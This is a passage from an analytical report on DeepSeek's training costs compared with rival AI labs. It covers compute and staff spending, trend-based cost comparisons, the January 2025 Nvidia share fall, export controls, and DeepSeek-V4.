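| 12.3%, as at Z.ai | $48 million |
| 9.6%, as at OpenAI | $61 million |

At 6.4%, the low end of MiniMax's range without Hailuo, the total would be $92 million. These amounts are illustrative, and DeepSeek could easily differ from the companies they are based on. MiniMax rents its research computing from cloud providers, whereas DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres and bears the cost of idle chips. DeepSeek also released other models in 2024, so its R&D compute spending that year would have been higher than an estimate based only on V3 and R1.

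DeepSeek's research may also have been unusually demanding. According to Patel and colleagues, a team spent several months developing multi-head latent attention, a technique that cuts the memory needed for a long conversation by about 93%. DeepSeek introduced it in V2 and reused it in V3. Such work would reduce the share of computing that went into final training runs.

Companies behind the leaders can copy methods that others have already tested, so Denain and Wu expected them to use a larger share of their computing for final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai does not, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that both Chinese companies still spent far more on experiments than on final runs, so copying had not removed the need to experiment.

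Companies can also benefit from a competitor's research by training on the output of its models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for this purpose, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had. Patel and colleagues thought that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. Where this happened, another company paid part of the cost of the resulting model.

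### Staff costs

Computing was the largest expense in both filings, well ahead of staff. Epoch AI divides the companies' spending as follows:

| | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Computing to serve users | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
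| Other | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
| Total | $314 million | $312 million |

MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on staff, and Z.ai spent two and a half times as much. The staff costs include pay in shares.

Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's workforce at only about 150 people in January 2025, and growing quickly, with alleged offers of over $1.3 million for promising candidates. Those offers can't have been typical. *Keeping up with the GPTs* puts junior researchers' pay at DeepSeek between $100,000 and $200,000 a year, around half of what OpenAI and Anthropic pay even after adjusting for living costs.

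If all 150 employees had earned junior researchers' pay, DeepSeek would have spent $15 million to $30 million a year on salaries. Senior researchers presumably earned more and support staff less. Even the lower figure is nearly three times V3's reported cost, although the staff worked on other projects too.

Keeping those researchers has since become more expensive. China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China's AI IPO Rush* (2026) describes reports that DeepSeek sought outside investment because rivals were recruiting its staff. The company raised $7.4 billion in June 2026 and offered its researchers stock options.

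### DeepSeek's planned listing

A stock-market listing could replace many of these estimates with audited accounts. DeepSeek planned to complete its financial report by the end of December 2026 and apply to list soon afterwards, according to 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) cites a September Reuters report that DeepSeek had hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies.

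Until then, DeepSeek's finances remain largely private. It reportedly raised another $15 billion that autumn, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). In late November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* identified the investors from company registration records because DeepSeek had not announced the details.

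Prospectuses for mainland Chinese listings normally include three years of accounts. If the accounts in DeepSeek's prospectus run to the end of 2026, they should cover 2024, when the company trained V3. The prospectus should also disclose significant dealings with High-Flyer, which would help show who paid for the chips.

Moonshot may also publish accounts, since it is considering a listing, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). Its filing could include the cost of the research and experiments that Yang Zhilin called a major part of the cost of Kimi K2 Thinking.

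## Whether the costs fit the trend, and how markets and governments reacted

Better methods and faster chips make it cheaper every year to train a model of a given ability. A low cost is therefore surprising only if it falls well below this trend.

### What the trend predicts for V3

Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 4 each year. They also attribute a faster rate, a factor of 10, to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. But in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay of 29 January 2025, Amodei guesses a factor of about 4 a year, including gains from hardware as well as methods. He mentions a factor of about 10 for rare, very large improvements, and for the drop in price between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released 15 months later. That drop is equivalent to a factor of about 6 a year,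 and it is in the price users pay, not the cost of training.

At a yearly factor of 4, the expected saving is:

saving = 4^(months between the models ÷ 12)

The verdict on V3 depends on which earlier model serves as the baseline:

| Baseline | Months before V3 | Expected saving | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 1.8 times | 11 times the GPU-hours |
| Llama 3 70B | 8 | 2.5 times | About twice the computation, for a weaker model |
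| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 to 10 | 2.2 to 3.2 times | 3.6 to 9 times the cost, if Claude cost $20 million to $50 million |

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, five months before V3. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) put its training at 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, against 2.788 million for V3, and judge Llama's performance comparable to V3's or worse. Even a tenfold yearly decline would produce only a 2.6-fold saving over those five months.

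Llama was easy to beat on GPU-hours, though, because it uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, about 11 times V3's 37 billion. The difference in GPU-hours is roughly what the two designs would imply, and V3's mixture-of-experts design was not new. Sanderson and colleagues warn that other differences between the models complicate the comparison with Llama. They put more trust in a 2022 experiment in which a mixture-of-experts model trained about 7 times faster than an ordinary one that used the same computation per token.

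Epoch AI chose a smaller baseline, Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much computation to train as V3 and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes this difference to ordinary algorithmic progress. The trend would predict a somewhat larger reduction in computation for a model of equal ability, but V3 was the better model, so this comparison doesn't show whether V3 beat the trend.

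### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

Amodei compares V3 with Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost "a few $10M's" to train. A year of normal progress should make an equally good model 3 to 4 times cheaper. Amodei also puts V3 about a factor of 2 behind Sonnet on the scaling curve, so a model as good as V3 should need about half as much computation as Sonnet. Together, these factors should make V3 about 8 times cheaper to train. Amodei concludes that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

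By this reckoning, V3 is on trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million (8 × $5.576 million). If Sonnet cost less, V3 was more expensive than the trend predicts. But Amodei also describes V3 as close to American models 7 to 10 months older, not a full year. Over that period, costs would be expected to fall by a factor of only 4.5 to 6.3, so V3 would be on trend if Sonnet cost between $25 million and $35 million. "A few" tens of millions could easily mean an amount in that range.

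The argument depends heavily on the factor of 2, which is a guess. Without it, V3 would have been on trend if Sonnet had cost $12 million to $18 million, so any cost of "a few" tens of millions would put V3 ahead of the trend. Amodei thought the factor was generous to DeepSeek, because Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding. However, Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and has never published Sonnet's exact cost. Patel and colleagues also put the cost in the tens of millions, but name no source. Their firm sells research on the chip industry, so it also has a commercial interest.

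Epoch AI, which does not sell a competing model, reached a similar view by a different method. It compared V3 with models from leading American companies and guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind them in software efficiency. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, it doubles in six months, so a leading American company could have trained a model equal to V3 with about half the computation.

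V3 could still be a real advance. Amodei calls it the true innovation of DeepSeek's two releases, and credits the company with better memory management and pushing the mixture-of-experts design further. Patel and colleagues think DeepSeek was the first to reach this combination of cost and capability, and they expected Western companies to copy its improvements almost immediately.

Much of the surprise probably came from gaps in the public data. Meta had published Llama's GPU-hours, but Anthropic and OpenAI kept theirs secret. The public figures therefore showed an elevenfold improvement in five months, even if the leading companies had privately made most of the same progress. DeepSeek competes on price, so it had a strong incentive to publish its number.

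### The market fall of 27 January 2025

DeepSeek had published V3's cost in December 2024, and markets barely reacted. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, and its free app soon overtook ChatGPT in downloads on Apple's App Store. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares closed down 16.86%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). No company had ever lost so much in a day. The previous record, also Nvidia's, was about $279 billion, according to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore.

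The fall spread beyond Nvidia. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported mid-afternoon losses of over 19% for the chip company Broadcom and about 15% for Oracle, an investor in the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project. Constellation and Vistra, two power companies whose shares had soared in 2024, lost 20% and more than 25% respectively. Investors evidently expected data centres to need fewer chips and less electricity.

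President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry that day but thought cheaper AI could be good for the country, Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*. On 28 January, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the National Security Council was looking into DeepSeek's security implications, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025). David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, raised the possibility of intellectual property theft, according to The News' *US evaluates effect of China AI app DeepSeek on national security*.

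None of them suggested that the United States needed fewer chips. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) quotes an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James who expected federal spending on AI infrastructure to rise. But on the day the market fell, Trump threatened tariffs of up to 100% on Taiwanese chips. Robert Trager of Oxford University pointed out that these would make American data centres much more expensive to build.

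### Whether cheap training means fewer chips

The investors' reasoning seems to have gone like this:

1. DeepSeek trained a model as good as the best American ones for $6 million.
2. American companies pay far more for the same result.
3. They will adopt DeepSeek's methods and buy fewer chips.

The $6 million was V3's training cost, but R1 had caught investors' attention. Meyer's article, for example, mistakenly gives "less than $6 million" as the cost of training R1. The error was small, since R1's reasoning training added only $294,000. Leaving out research costs mattered far more, and Bank of America called the figure "misleading" for that reason, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

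The omission distorts any comparison with American spending. McKenna's article puts DeepSeek's cost at 3% to 5% of what OpenAI reportedly spent to develop its reasoning model o1, which implies that OpenAI spent $120 million to $200 million. If that estimate includes research, it covers more than a final training run. Amodei rejects the popular claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost American companies billions. Sonnet cost between 4 and 9 times as much as DeepSeek's model, which came out months later.

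A more careful version of the investors' argument could still be right even if V3 didn't beat the trend. Trager thought they were betting on the "fast follower", a company that lets others pay to develop frontier models and soon afterwards captures much of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. If ordinary progress lets a follower match last year's best model for a quarter of the money, the leader may struggle to earn back its investment. Trager said nobody yet knew whether this was so.

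Prices partly supported the worry. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, which performed about as well. Epoch AI attributes most of this difference to OpenAI's profit margin, not to R1's efficiency. Price competition could hurt companies that sell AI models, but it is no reason for their customers to use less computing. Amodei found Nvidia's fall "baffling" and thought the release threatened Nvidia even less than it threatened AI companies.

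The weakest part of the reasoning is the conclusion that cheaper training means fewer chips. The effect depends on how much more AI people want when its price falls:

change in chip demand = growth in AI work ÷ gain in efficiency

If methods become 4 times as efficient, demand for chips falls only if buyers want less than 4 times as much work, and rises if they want more. The second case is known as the Jevons paradox, after the economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Amodei expected companies to put every saving into smarter models because he thought greater intelligence was so valuable. Patel and colleagues considered the Jevons argument overhyped but closer to the truth than investors' view, and reported that demand for DeepSeek's models was already affecting the price of H100 and H200 chips.

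Demand for computing power kept growing, contrary to what investors expected in January 2025. Rents for H100s rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, and DeepSeek itself reportedly spent about nine times as much on infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026 as in the whole of 2025. Cheaper training didn't prevent this growth, but it may not have caused it either, since demand might have grown as much without any gain in efficiency.

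The worry about American developers' profits has lasted longer. In November 2025, Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* argued that American companies' growing use of cheap Chinese models should add to concerns about an AI bubble. Its examples included the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who had moved much of his company's work to Kimi K2 because it was better and far cheaper than models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

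### Two readings of the export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rules covered the H100 but not the H800, which remained legal to sell there until the government tightened the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s more than a year later.

Some commentators took V3 as proof that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that they might even be speeding up China's progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing more efficiently, while costing American companies sales. Amodei disputes that explanation, saying that DeepSeek had enough chips that it was not much more constrained than its American rivals.

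The other reading is that the controls work with a delay. Amodei thought DeepSeek's H800s had probably shipped before the ban, and Patel and colleagues also attribute the size of its cluster to the lag in the controls. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15%, and might need another year or two to have a substantial effect. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's founder complaining in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

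The cost trend gives a rough estimate of the delay to expect. If efficiency improves by a factor of 4 each year, a developer with 10% to 15% less computing power falls only four to six weeks behind, a delay nobody could have detected by looking at V3. To keep a rival two years behind, the controls would have to leave it with one-sixteenth of the computing power, assuming it discovers or copies better methods just as quickly.

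That assumption may overestimate the rival. Sanderson and colleagues distinguish improvements that help at any scale from those that help mainly in large training runs. In their experiments on small models, a combination of the first type had the same effect as up to 3.5 times more computation, while the second type made results worse at the smallest scale and had roughly no net effect as the models grew. They place mixture-of-experts in the second type. They conclude that chip controls can slow progress but not stop it.

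V3 was a poor test of the export controls because its final run used only 2,048 chips. Amodei thinks the controls are meant to deny China the millions of chips that the most powerful future models will need, which would be hard to smuggle in secret, and doubts that anyone designed them to block a few tens of thousands. Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, though Amodei had argued for stronger controls before R1 came out. Nvidia has the opposite interest because the controls reduce its sales.

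### DeepSeek-V4 and the evidence since

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model on 24 April 2026. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two versions. The larger, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about 3 times V3's pre-training computation. The smaller version, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which took about three-quarters of the computation used for V3. Its base model still beat that of DeepSeek-V3.2, an updated V3, on most of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek could therefore build a better model with less computation, but it also trained a much larger one, as one would expect from Amodei's argument about reinvested savings.

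DeepSeek published no training cost for V4-Pro, and its technical report also omits the GPU-hours, cluster size and type of chip used for training. At V3's cost per FLOP, pre-training V4-Pro would have cost about $16 million, but that estimate means little without knowing the hardware. Gordon (2026) writes in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips for training. In the technical report, DeepSeek says only that it tested one of its techniques, which moves data between experts, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

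A cost figure for V4's final run would also have left out more than V3's did, because DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then used more than ten of them as teachers for the released model. V4's pre-training was less smooth than V3's. When the model's error jumped suddenly, DeepSeek had to return to earlier states and switch temporarily to a slower training method.

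DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best models by 3 to 6 months in reasoning. Epoch AI's estimate for V3 was about six months, so the gap had not obviously widened, even though part of the delay that Bresnick expected had passed. However, the two estimates measure different things, and DeepSeek made the later one itself. American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of copying American models by training on their output. Such copying could hide the effect of a chip shortage. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

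The newsletter article *DeepSeek-V4: A Need for Reassessment* notes that Nvidia's shares did not repeat their fall of January 2025. The largest early moves that Gordon reported were in Chinese companies. The chipmaker SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's AI processors, rose 10% in Hong Kong, while MiniMax and Z.ai's parent company each lost more than 9%. But DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that July, as the latest Chinese model to shake financial markets.

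After K3's release, the investment bank UBS estimated that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as the best foreign ones. *Chinese AI's Cost Advantage Keeps Growing, UBS Securities Says* (Zhang, 2026) attributes the estimate to the analyst Xiong Wei and cites only data compiled by UBS as its basis. Xiong attributed the gap more to better algorithms and engineering than to the smaller size of Chinese models. UBS earns money from investors who trade technology shares, and Xiong was making a case for Chinese models' growing market share.

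In September, Xiong said some Chinese companies' research and development costs may be less than 10% of their foreign peers', this time citing calculations from public data. Zhang's *Chinese AI Models Are Winning on Efficiency, Not Subsidies, UBS Securities Says* also reports Xiong's point that American companies keep most technical details secret. The claim about research spending is plausible, since MiniMax and Z.ai spent only about 3% and 4% as much as OpenAI on R&D compute. But a company can spend less by attempting less, so a low total doesn't show that it trains equally good models more cheaply.

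UBS's estimate of training costs would be more remarkable if it held for models of equal ability. At the usual rate of progress, a lag of 3 to 6 months explains a cost reduction by a factor of 1.4 to 2. If the reduction were tenfold, the remaining factor of 5 to 7 would need another explanation, such as better engineering, cheaper computing or training on other companies' output. The estimate might also compare the cost of final training runs in China with broader costs abroad, and UBS has not published enough detail to rule that out.
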